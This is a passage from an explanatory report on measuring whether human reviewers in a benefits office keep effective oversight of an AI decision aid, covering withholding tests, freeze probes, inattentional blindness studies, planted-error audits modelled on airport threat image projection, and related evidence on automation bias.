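A stronger study would introduce the AI at randomly chosen centres first and leave the others without it for a while. The benefits office could do the same with its reviewers. Suppose that over a year, reviewers who use the system fall from 88 to 82 per cent accuracy on withheld claims, while colleagues still without it fall from 88 to 86 per cent on the same kinds of claim. Harder claims probably account for 2 points of the first group's 6-point drop. The other 4 points are an estimate of the skill lost to using the system.

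Reviewers can lose more than their unaided accuracy. In an opinion article, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own experiments, in which systems that gave direct answers were associated with growing reliance. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people were worse at detecting even obvious errors. The article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. Claims reviewed without the AI would not reveal this problem, because they give the reviewer no wrong recommendation to resist.

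### Giving the work back for a while

Withholding may also change how people behave when the system returns. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, tested this with a flight simulator. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They also had to notice when the automation failed to deal with a fault. The experiment had three 30-minute sessions.

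For the first 40 minutes, all participants were poor at noticing the automation's failures. In one group, everyone then took over the gauges for 10 minutes before the automation resumed. In another, only those who had been monitoring badly did so. Control groups kept the automation throughout. Both groups that had a period of manual work detected significantly more automation failures after it than before.

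The finding supports regularly withholding the AI system as a remedy as well as a test. It doesn't show how long the benefit lasts, since only 40 minutes of the experiment remained after the manual period. Watching gauges is also simpler than judging a forty-page file. A reviewer's problem may instead be lack of time, which extra manual work would make worse.

If the effect does carry over to offices, it complicates the test, because reviewers who decide every tenth claim alone may stay more alert on the other nine. If an office measures good oversight during such a month and then stops withholding the system to save money, its oversight could get worse. Permanently withholding the system for a small share of claims would be safer. That would deny some claimants whatever help the system gives, which needs its own justification. The office can avoid this by having reviewers decide copies of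 claims without the system while colleagues handle the originals normally.

### Removing one part at a time

An AI system usually shows several things on the screen, and hiding them all doesn't show which one influences the reviewer. In partial withholding, the office removes each part separately. Suppose the benefits system always shows its recommendation, and may add a risk score, a summary of the file and highlighted passages. Each addition can be on or off, which gives eight versions of the screen (2 × 2 × 2).

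To see which part leads people to accept mistakes, the office could take 400 past claims on which the recommendation was wrong and randomly assign 50 to each version. Each part then appears on 200 claims and is missing from the other 200. The results might look like this:

| Part of the screen | Wrong recommendations accepted when shown | When hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 62% | 60% | 2 points |
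| Summary | 74% | 48% | 26 points |
| Highlighting | 64% | 58% | 6 points |

The effect of the summary has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 17 to 35 points, while the other two differences could easily be due to chance. The office could, for example, show the summary only after the reviewer has opened the file. It should first run the same test on claims where the recommendation was right, in case the summary also leads reviewers to accept more correct recommendations.

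The effect of one part can also depend on another. For example, highlighting might help reviewers who have no summary but make no difference to those who have one. Testing this means comparing smaller groups, so the office would need roughly four times as many claims to measure such an interaction as precisely as the effect of a single part.

Awuah and colleagues used a simple version of this design. In the assisted group, half of the applications came with GPT-4's grade alone, and the other half also came with its reasons. The reasons made staff follow the grade more often, but only for essays that detection software did not attribute to a language model. A test that only compared staff with and without GPT-4's help could not have shown this difference. The researchers suspect that staff could tell from the reasons that GPT-4 had not considered who wrote the essay, so they ignored its advice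 when they thought they recognised machine-written text.

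## Stopping the work to ask what the reviewer has noticed

A withholding test compares decisions, so it can show that a summary leads reviewers to accept more mistakes, but not what they overlooked. A reviewer who orders recovery in the earnings claim may never have opened the employer's letter, or may have read it and misjudged its meaning. A freeze probe can show which happened, because she answers questions about the file while the screen is hidden.

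People judge their own attentiveness badly, so asking reviewers about it afterwards would be easier but unreliable. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) combines 14 systematic reviews of ways to measure situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on during a task. Most of the studies in those reviews found no significant correlation between people's ratings of their own awareness and their answers to factual questions. The ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload, and people may rate their awareness higher when the task has gone well.

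### Endsley's technique

The best-known freeze probe is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley developed for flight simulators in the 1980s. It works like this:

1. The tester analyses the job to establish what someone needs to know at each stage, and writes questions from that analysis.
2. During the simulation, the tester stops the task at an unpredictable moment and hides the displays.
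3. The participant answers questions about what she has perceived, what it means and what will happen next. A pilot might have to say how much fuel is left, whether it is enough to reach the airport, and how much will remain on landing.
4. The simulation resumes, and the tester later scores the answers against its record or against the answers of experts who had full information.

Every question should be relevant to the job and have a plainly right or wrong answer, according to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*. *‘Situation awareness’ in midwifery practice*, a review, criticises one training study for asking all its questions after the simulation had ended instead of freezing it at random points to ask them.

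*The effect of working memory training on situation awareness* describes a study in which participants in a flight simulator answered 38 questions over six pauses of up to five minutes each, turning away from the displays to write. The researchers added all the correct answers into a single score, which is convenient but means that a pilot who knew everything except how much fuel was left would get nearly full marks.

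### The memory objection and the visible display

Endsley's own meta-analysis (2021), whose results Moens and colleagues report, measured how often the technique detected a difference in awareness that researchers had expected, for example between novices and experts. It did so in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, and in 94 per cent of the 64 studies that used the technique as intended, with freezes, enough participants and a separate analysis of each question or level.

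SAGAT has more extensive evidence behind it than any other measure of situation awareness, and Moens and colleagues recommend it as current best practice. But its inventor compiled much of this evidence, and a measure does well in the count by finding what researchers expected to find. Studies that found no difference may also have gone unpublished. An older review by Salmon et al., *Situation awareness measurement*, concluded that no existing technique was both valid and reliable for military command and control.

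One objection to freezing the task is that it tests memory. A pilot who can read the altimeter in half a second has little reason to memorise the altitude. The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) addresses this by leaving the display visible. The tester asks one question at a time while the work continues, and the person being tested can postpone a question until she is ready. The tester records whether the answer is right and how long it takes. A fast answer suggests that she knew the fact or knew exactly where to find it.

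SPAM seems fairer to people who work with information in front of them, but it did worse in Endsley's comparison, detecting the expected difference in only 64 per cent of studies. Its scores also vary with workload, and people who can postpone a question may wait for an easy moment. The meta-analytic evidence that Moens and colleagues cover does not support the idea that SAGAT scores depend on working memory.

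The evidence conflicts on which technique disturbs the work more. One review found that SPAM harmed performance or increased workload in 6 of 15 studies, while SAGAT did so in none of 11. Other reviews describe SAGAT as intrusive, and a study in construction found SPAM less intrusive. Freezing the work for SAGAT is plainly unsuitable during an operation on a live patient, but the review of a benefits claim can be paused for five minutes.

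Low reliability is a more serious weakness for an office that wants to grade individual reviewers. One study of nursing students assessed SAGAT using Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a set of questions ranks the same people. Alpha ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. A freeze probe is therefore better suited to comparing groups, such as reviewers with and without the AI system, than to deciding whether one reviewer is good enough. Knowing more also doesn't guarantee deciding well. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and performance.

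### Freezing a benefits claim

The technique needs to be adapted for case files. A cockpit display shows the present state of the aircraft, but a reviewer reads a file page by page. If the tester stops her halfway, she may not know about the employer's letter because she hasn't reached it. The software should therefore choose claims at random and freeze each one when the reviewer submits her decision, before it takes effect. After answering the test questions, she can reopen the file and change her decision, so she can correct any mistake the test has brought to her attention before it affects the claimant.

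The tester writes the questions beforehand, using the list of material facts that an independent panel draws up for a reconstruction. Half the questions are about details the system mentioned, and half are about secondary details. They should be open questions, such as "What does the file show about wages in May?" A reviewer could guess the answer to a yes-or-no question such as "Is there a letter from the employer?" half the time, and would also learn from the question what to look for. To test understanding as well as perception, the tester could ask whether anything in the file casts doubt on the overpayment, and what will happen to the claimant's next payment if the decision stands.

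Reviewers will probably recall fewer secondary details even without the system, because facts that a summary leaves out tend to be less prominent in the file. So the office also has to freeze some claims on which it has withheld the system at random. It runs the system silently on those claims, which lets the tester sort the details by what the hidden summary would have mentioned. The results might be:

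| Details recalled | Without the system | With the system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned by the system | 75% | 90% | +15 points |
| Secondary details | 65% | 40% | −25 points |
| Gap between them | 10 points | 50 points | +40 points |

Ten points of the gap exist even without the system, and the other 40 are associated with its use. Of those 40, 15 come from reviewers remembering more of what the system mentioned, which is harmless or even useful. The other 25 come from reviewers knowing less about the rest of the file. The office should report both changes, because the gap would also widen if the summary helped reviewers remember its contents while they kept reading the rest of the file.

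A single total would hide the problem, as it would in a reconstruction. For a claim with nine mentioned details and three secondary ones, like the earnings claim, reviewers would recall 72.5 per cent of all details without the system and 77.5 per cent with it, so they would seem better informed with the system.

Suppose the office stops work on 200 claims, half of them with the system, and asks two questions of each type at each stop. Each percentage in the table then rests on 200 answers. If the answers are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the 40 points runs from about 28 to 52.

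The first freeze also affects the results of later ones, because a reviewer who has just failed a question about correspondence will read the correspondence in the next claim. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, describe the same difficulty in experiments with unexpected objects, where people start watching for something odd once researchers have asked whether they saw it. The tester should therefore report the results of each reviewer's first freeze separately, because they are the best guide to how that reviewer normally works.

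### Missing things in plain view

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something fully visible but unexpected while attending to something else. In an experiment by Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), radiologists searched sets of lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. The last set contained an image of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. As Hults and colleagues recount, 20 of the 24 radiologists missed it, and eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. A log showing that a reviewer had page 31 open for a minute would therefore be poor evidence that she noticed the letter on it.

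Later researchers repeated the experiment with larger groups and more realistic findings. In an online survey of 699 anaesthesiologists and trainees, only 34 (4.9 per cent) reported a gorilla's head in the shadow of the heart on a chest X-ray. But the researchers only asked respondents whether they had any comments on the case, so some may have noticed the gorilla without mentioning it. In another study, 50 radiologists looked for lung nodules in a series of scans. The last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three radiologists failed to report the mass, and 15 failed to report the lymph nodes. This study is closer to the example of the employer's letter, because noticing the mass would have mattered to a real patient.

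A related error, satisfaction of search, occurs when someone finds one problem and stops looking for others. A benefits reviewer who confirms that the declared earnings don't match the tax records might feel that she has found everything important in the file, and never learn why they don't match.

Some experiments suggest that a helpful display can make people more likely to miss something unexpected. In one, ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees steered a camera to a target inside a model cadaver. Those given a display that outlined the arteries and nerves steered more accurately, but only 1 of the 15 noticed either a stray screw or a misplaced optic nerve, compared with 12 of the 17 without the display.

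A different study found no such effect when surgeons watched a video with or without an overlay, but how busy they were did matter. Of those who had to count instrument movements, 8 per cent noticed a swab at the edge of the picture, compared with 47 per cent of those with nothing to count. The surgical display may therefore have done harm by giving people more to manage, which an AI summary might not do. However, a caseload of forty claims could have the same effect on its own.

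Hults and colleagues think that few of the medical studies strictly demonstrate inattentional blindness. Radiologists partly expect findings outside their main task, for example, and several experiments used more than one surprise. The distinction makes no difference to the patient, but it affects the remedy. Across 74 samples, ability tests that predict how well people control their attention hardly predicted who would notice something truly unexpected. If reviewers miss things because of inattentional blindness, the office can't prevent this by hiring people who score well on such tests.

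Hults and colleagues suggest adding a second reviewer with different expectations or a different task. The office could ask one official whether the recommendation is right and ask another what in the file the recommendation doesn't explain. The second official would then be looking for facts that a reviewer might otherwise not expect. In a study of 60 patients with known brain lesions, neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21. Two radiologists who knew which type of lesion to look for found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients.

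### Lesions that the software did not mark

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which marks suspicious spots on medical images, has some of the same effects as a summary. In 2012, Drew and colleagues tested an artificial CAD system designed to perform like a good commercial one. According to *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, people with CAD spent much more time on the marked areas and searched the rest of the image less completely. They found more of the marked targets but fewer of the unmarked ones. These effects roughly cancelled out, so a test that measured only the total number of targets found would have missed them.

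Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found a similar effect with mammograms. People were more likely to misjudge a mass if it lay outside the area that the computer-aided detection (CAD) software had marked. The marks themselves may be part of the cause, since Patterson and Kunar (2024) point out in *The message matters* that bright marks attract attention and cover some of the tissue. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports that telling people about CAD's drawbacks beforehand reduced their over-reliance on it while preserving its benefits.

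Current AI misses less than those systems did, and it clearly helps people find what it is designed to detect. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis, found that readers detected more lung nodules with AI. *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, a study of cancer that had spread to the liver, found that radiologists seemed to overlook further tumours after finding an obvious one, an error called satisfaction of search, and that AI prompts partly corrected this.

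It is less clear how closely readers look at what the AI has not flagged. In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, readers examined pictures from a camera that patients had swallowed. They missed 211 of 1,550 lesions without AI and only 18 with it, but every lesion they recorded with AI was one it had flagged. This would happen if they searched everywhere and there was almost nothing left to find, but also if they looked only at what the AI flagged. Freezing the work and asking readers about unflagged pictures could distinguish these possibilities.

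*AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* gives more direct cause for concern. Readers became much more accurate overall, but when the AI missed a finding, they missed it too in 70 per cent of cases. This doesn't prove that the AI caused their misses, because they might have missed the same findings unaided. Settling that would require a comparison with their unaided readings of the same images.

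Radiologists can also find what AI has missed. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* examined 86 instances in which at least five of seven radiologists disagreed with the AI. The radiologists were right in 76 of them, including 52 in which the AI had missed a fracture. This is good evidence that people using AI don't stop looking altogether. But the count includes only disagreements, so it leaves out any fracture that both the AI and most of the radiologists missed.

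All these studies concern findings that the AI was meant to detect. Direct tests of incidental findings, which lie outside the purpose of the scan, seem to be scarce. *Deep learning model for automatic detection of incidental adrenal abnormalities* notes that radiologists reading lung-screening scans often neglect the adrenal glands because they are concentrating on the lungs. AI that marks only lung nodules could narrow their attention further, or save them time to look elsewhere. The office doesn't know which effect its summaries have, and would have to run its own test to find out.

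### Physicians who kept believing a wrong label

Reviewers may also fail to notice evidence that accumulates over many cases. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would learn from experience that an AI's classification was wrong. In the first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the classification, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

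The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. Yet physicians gave the drug to 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 per cent of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The right answer for both was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. Their average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the other.

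The physicians' treatment choices made the labels look right. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the others, only because more of them received the drug. A physician who treated nearly everyone in the "highly sensitive" group would also see only about three untreated patients in it, too few to learn how people did without the drug.

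The second experiment, with 118 other physicians, removed the difference in total recoveries. The drug was useless, and 70 per cent of patients in both groups recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37 per cent of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the right answer was 0 for both.

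Some of this error may come from the rating scale. In both experiments, the ratings for the "highly sensitive" group are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Physicians may have reported that percentage instead of working out how much the drug had improved the patients' chances. But this can't explain why they rated the two groups differently, since treated patients recovered equally often in both groups.

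Vinas and colleagues are careful about how far their results extend. They recruited participants online and relied on their word that they were doctors. In practice, physicians also know a patient's history and have more than two options. Nobody told the participants whether the AI had been validated, and doctors usually have good reason to follow an established classification, so deferring to the AI when treating an unknown disease may have been sensible. That justifies the treatment decisions better than the final ratings, in which the physicians judged what the drug had done for patients whose recoveries they had just seen. The experiments also had no group given labels from another source, so they don't show that physicians trust an AI's label more than a colleague's. An earlier study by the same researchers found the same pattern in members of the public.

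Benefits reviewers get much worse feedback, since an appeal may take months and most wrong decisions never lead to one. In the heart-sound experiment, few people noticed unprompted that the system had become less reliable. A freeze probe can test whether reviewers have noticed such a change by including questions about recent cases. For example, the tester could ask how many of the last ten earnings mismatches had payslips that supported the system's figure, then check the answer against the files.

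### Which details should count

A reviewer could reasonably object that ignoring details is part of doing the job well. An experienced official knows which pages of a forty-page file usually matter, and a test that penalised her for skipping the rest would favour slow beginners.

Research on expertise gives this objection some support. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that expertise can make people more likely to miss an unexpected object. But skilled basketball players were more likely than novices to notice a gorilla walking through a basketball video, and in a simulated traffic stop, 33 per cent of experienced police officers overlooked a gun on the dashboard, compared with 58 per cent of trainees. The results may differ because a gun matters to a police officer, whereas a gorilla has no bearing on whether a patient has lung cancer.

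The same problem arises with text. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, asked physicians to interpret four written radiology reports, one of which contained either a misplaced examination finding or a quotation from the television series *Doctor Who*. A physician who skipped the quotation could still treat the patient correctly. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* notes that many real but incidental findings also require no action, and that reporting them can lead to needless worry and treatment.

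An audit of secondary details must therefore test only material facts, those that could change the decision. If the tester includes trivial details too, such as the date of a routine acknowledgement, the overall score does not show how many of the material ones reviewers recalled. Suppose one detail in three is material and reviewers recall 40 per cent of the total. They may have recalled 70 per cent of the material details and 25 per cent of the trivial ones, roughly what one would hope for from an efficient expert, or they may have recalled 40 per cent of each.

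To check whether a detail matters, the panel can decide the claim with the detail in the file while other experts decide it without the detail. If both reach the same decision, the detail shouldn't count by itself. Some facts matter only in combination, so the panel should test those together. For example, the claimant's phone call and a bank statement with one wage payment missing each prove little alone, but together they might justify asking the employer before recovering any money.

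Something else in the file can also make a detail irrelevant. If the claimant moved abroad before the claim began and so was never eligible, a reviewer who establishes this doesn't need to know her savings. The tester should let reviewers answer that she was ineligible, and mark this right if the panel agrees that residence settles the claim.

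## Planting known errors among the recommendations

Planting a known error among the real recommendations tests whether a reviewer rejects wrong recommendations during routine work. A freeze probe interrupts her and shows only what she knows about a claim.

### False weapons in real bags

Airports run the oldest routine version of this test, threat image projection (TIP), which adds false images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing it at checkpoints when Route Fifty published *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle to remarks the psychologist Donald Broadbent made in 1964 about radar monitoring and industrial inspection.

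According to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), it works like this:

1. The system chooses a few bags, usually 1 to 4 per cent, and adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of each.
2. The screener, who knows that such tests happen but not when, presses a button if she suspects a prohibited item.
3. The system tells her at once whether the item was false.
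4. If it was, the false image disappears and she examines the real bag again. If it wasn't, staff search the bag.
5. The system records a hit or a miss, and these add up to a score over several months.

Aviation law requires regular checks on each screener, whereas the AI Act requires no test of reviewers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), as retained in the UK, requires an evaluation of every X-ray screener every six months. The screener must receive the results, and her employer must use them to plan her training. TIP can also count as training if the library holds at least 6,000 images of 1,500 different threat articles and she spends at least a third of her working hours on the equipment. The alternative is six hours of classroom or computer training every six months.

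In the EU, an amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025), tightened screeners' recertification on 1 January 2026. Screeners must now pass a theory test, a standardised image test, and either a practical test or an evaluation of their operational performance. At many airports, a screener whose threat image projection (TIP) score falls below a minimum must retrain and pass an image test before resuming screening, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022).

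### Whether the scores predict real detection

A screener could do well on projected images and badly on real weapons. Buser and colleagues examined this with four years of data from a European airport, covering almost 1.2 million projected images and 728 screeners. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. For each of 1,184 covert tests, the researchers averaged the screener's results on projected images from the six months before and after the test.

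Screeners with higher TIP scores did better in the covert tests. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of success. Screeners found 79 per cent of the real items on average, and at 1.5 times those odds they would find about 85 per cent. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues, cited by Buser and colleagues, found a correlation of 0.31 in one set of data and none in another.

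TIP scores therefore seem useful for comparing screeners once each has seen about a hundred projected images, but they overstate how many real threats a screener would find. Screeners at this airport caught a larger share of projected items than of real ones. Some projected images are probably too easy to spot. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners judged that 34 per cent of a sample contained visible flaws or implausible scenes, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The airport's system also gave no usable false alarm rate, because screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons such as too much liquid.

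### Planting errors in the benefits office

The benefits office could adapt the procedure as follows.

1. **Collect real failures.** The tester gathers mistakes that the system has actually made, from successful appeals, complaints and faults reported by the supplier. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* similarly recommends a large library of items that represent what screeners have to find. Known failures are the ones that somebody noticed, so the tester should add mistakes that an expert panel finds by working from raw files.
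2. **Grade them by difficulty.** Some errors should be obvious and others fluent but wrong. A few experienced officials outside the test can try them first, because testers easily misjudge how hard their own mistakes are to spot.
3. **Insert them at random.** The software picks claims on which the panel has confirmed that the original recommendation was right, and swaps in the altered version. The summary and any risk score must change to match it.
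4. **Record the response.** The log should show whether the reviewer approved, overrode or referred the claim, what she decided instead, and why.
5. **Remove the error.** The software holds every altered claim until the tester has restored the original recommendation. A reviewer then decides the real claim, just as a screener looks at the real bag again.

Airports replace old threat images because screeners can learn to recognise them. STAC's *Bibliothèque d'images fictives ou d'images de menaces (TIP)* (2026), an official French list of TIP libraries, gives an expiry date for each one. The office should retire its planted errors too.

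The planted errors should include omissions as well as wrong answers, because a reviewer can check a wrong answer on the screen but has to notice an omission without a prompt. The tester can create an omission by deleting a material fact from the summary or by removing a warning that the system rightly raised. For example, the system might have noted that a claimant seems to qualify for a disability supplement. If the tester deletes that note, a reviewer who relies on the system will approve a payment that lacks the supplement but is otherwise correct.

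Suppose the office plants 200 errors over several months, with these results:

| Type of error | Example | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | The summary puts savings below the limit, but the recommendation refuses the claim for exceeding it | 50 | 48 |
| Contradicted by a document | The summary misstates the balance on a bank statement | 50 | 35 |
| Fluent but wrong | The recommendation quotes the right rule and applies it to the wrong year's earnings | 50 | 20 |
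| Omission | Every sentence is accurate, but the summary leaves out the employer's letter | 50 | 10 |

Reviewers caught 113 of the 200 planted errors, or 56.5 per cent. That figure depends on which errors the tester chose. If all of them had been obvious, reviewers would have caught 96 per cent. If the system's real failures are 5 per cent obvious, 25 per cent contradicted by a document, 30 per cent fluent and 40 per cent omissions, reviewers would catch about 42 per cent of them at the same rates. The office should report the catch rate for each type of error separately and use the weighted figure if it needs a single number.

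Planted errors provide only a hit rate, so the tester also needs the false alarm rate from a sample of unaltered recommendations.

### Physicians given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received error-free recommendations, while for the other half the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six.

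The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice. About 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

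These averages cover all six cases, but the advice differed on only three. If the errors affected only those three, the reasoning scores on them fell by about 23 points, twice the unadjusted difference. The course evidently did not prevent the drop, but the trial had no untrained group to show whether the course helped.

The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, treats a larger gap between the groups as a sign of stronger automation bias, but the gap also reflects the benefit of correct advice, which the comparison group received on the same cases. If physicians would score 70 per cent on those three cases without AI, 85 per cent with correct advice and 62 per cent with wrong advice, then 15 points of the 23-point gap would come from not having correct advice and only 8 from being misled. A third group working without AI would have separated the two effects.

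*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy in a second trial. The researchers gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, three of the six recommendations contained errors for both groups. One group also saw a nudge, a prompt that steers people without restricting their choices. It reported ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and used a traffic light to rate the accuracy of each recommendation. The researchers calculated these ratings by averaging the output of three language models from different families.

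The nudged physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups faced the same errors, so the difference reflects the nudge. But the nudge had two parts, and the trial doesn't show which one worked. Physicians may have read the flagged cases more closely, or they may have followed the traffic light instead of ChatGPT. An office that adopted such a display should plant some errors that get a green light, because the display could make reviewers worse at catching them.

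### Marks labelled as human or AI work

Vinas and colleagues could not tell whether physicians trusted an AI's classification more than they would have trusted a colleague's. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment that can answer this kind of question. Education experts reviewed identical student work with a deliberately wrong mark, which they could revise. The researchers randomly labeled the mark as a person's or an AI's, and randomly made it too harsh or too lenient.

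The study measured the "grading fairness gap", the distance between the expert's revised mark and the objective rating of the work. The gap was 22 per cent larger under the AI label when the planted mark was too harsh, but the label made no detectable difference when the mark was too lenient.

The 22 per cent is the increase in the gap between the deserved mark and the experts' average mark when the planted mark is attributed to an AI instead of a person. Suppose a piece of work deserves 70 and the planted mark is 50. If experts raise the mark to 60 on average when they think a person gave it, the gap is 10 marks. Under the AI label the gap would be 12.2 marks, so they would raise the mark to only 57.8 and the student would lose another 2.2 marks. The figure does not mean that experts missed 22 per cent more errors, and its practical importance depends on the size of the original gap. If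 that gap were only one mark, the AI label would add about a fifth of a mark.

Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the effect to experts crediting the algorithm with more ability and responsibility when it marked harshly. This explanation is less secure than the main result, because the researchers randomized the labels but not the experts' opinions of the algorithm. For the benefits office, the direction of the error matters most, because a test that planted only overpayments could miss a tendency to let wrong refusals stand. The tester should therefore plant wrong refusals as well as overpayments.

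### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Sometimes a malfunction introduces the errors. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool to help hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool used administrative records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. If it estimated a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, it labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that faulty database queries had returned zeros for some inputs, so some scores were wrong.

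De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and decided up to December 2017. Staff investigated 66 per cent of all cases the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those it labelled wrongly. They therefore overrode 43 per cent of the wrong labels, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval.

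Staff did even better when the score was too low, which is the equivalent of an omission. Among cases shown with scores from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the rest. The county provided services in more than half of the underrated cases that staff investigated, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range. Staff had evidently picked out families with greater needs.

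Staff took some account of the tool. Before its introduction, they investigated 58 per cent of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards 71 per cent.

This is some of the best evidence that human review can work, because the decisions were real and nobody knew they were part of a test. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result. Staff could hear the call and look up the original records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so later recruits might not do as well. The tool showed only a number, with no explanation or list of inputs. Seeing the inputs might have helped staff discover the fault, but it might also have persuaded them that they didn't need to check the records.

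The evidence has limits. Staff still investigated more than half of the wrongly labelled cases. Many scores were only slightly wrong. The fault did not affect cases at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The comparison also uses the corrected score, which is only a prediction, as its standard. Staff could have compensated for a wrong score by relying on what the caller said, without suspecting the tool.

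The benefits office can use real malfunctions in the same way. Whenever it discovers one, it can list the recommendations that the malfunction changed and count how many of them reviewers overrode before anyone knew about it. This takes little effort and involves no deception, but the office can't choose the errors, and they may have harmed claimants.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss targets more often when the targets are rare. As evidence for this "prevalence effect", Buser and colleagues cite several experiments, including some by Wolfe and colleagues from 2005 and 2007. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* attributes the effect to a shift in how people respond. In signal detection terms, they raise their threshold for objecting without losing sensitivity.

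Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2 sets her threshold wherever it gives her the fewest mistakes in total. If a share p of recommendations is wrong, that point is

threshold = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. The threshold counts standard deviations above the average suspicion that a right recommendation arouses. As p falls, the second term grows and she needs stronger suspicion before she objects.

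| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Wrong ones she catches | Right ones she overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

Her sensitivity is the same in every row. Real reviewers don't know p and probably adjust less than this.

Half of the recommendations were wrong in the flawed-advice group of the first trial by Qazi and colleagues, and in both groups of the second. Physicians who spotted one error may have become suspicious of the rest. If so, they would catch a smaller share of errors in a clinic where the AI is nearly always right.

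It also affects the office's own test. If the tester alters 50 of the 950 right recommendations, the share of wrong ones doubles from 5 to 10 per cent. Once the reviewer in the table has adjusted to the higher share, she catches 46 per cent of errors, and the office reports that figure. After the tester stops planting errors and she adjusts back, she catches 32 per cent.

Planting errors distorts the error rate most when the system makes few errors of its own. If a system makes one error in 1,000 recommendations and the tester plants 20 more, errors become 21 times as common. If 50 recommendations are already wrong, planting 10 more errors raises the total by only a fifth.

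### A remedy as well as a test

Planting errors can make reviewers more alert, which makes it a flawed measure of ordinary work but may also make it a useful remedy. The aviation officials quoted by Route Fifty hoped from the beginning that false threats would make screeners more diligent. In the example, the reviewer catches about 23 of the 50 genuine errors a month while the planting continues, instead of 16.

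But she also overrides about 17 correct recommendations instead of 6. These 11 extra mistakes outnumber the 7 extra catches, so planting errors reduces total harm only if a missed error is more than about 1.5 times as harmful as a wrong override.

Planting errors could also improve sensitivity, since reviewers learn at once what they missed. In airport screening, Buser and colleagues found that TIP scores rose over the four years they studied, but they could not tell whether screeners had become better at finding threats or had just grown familiar with the images.

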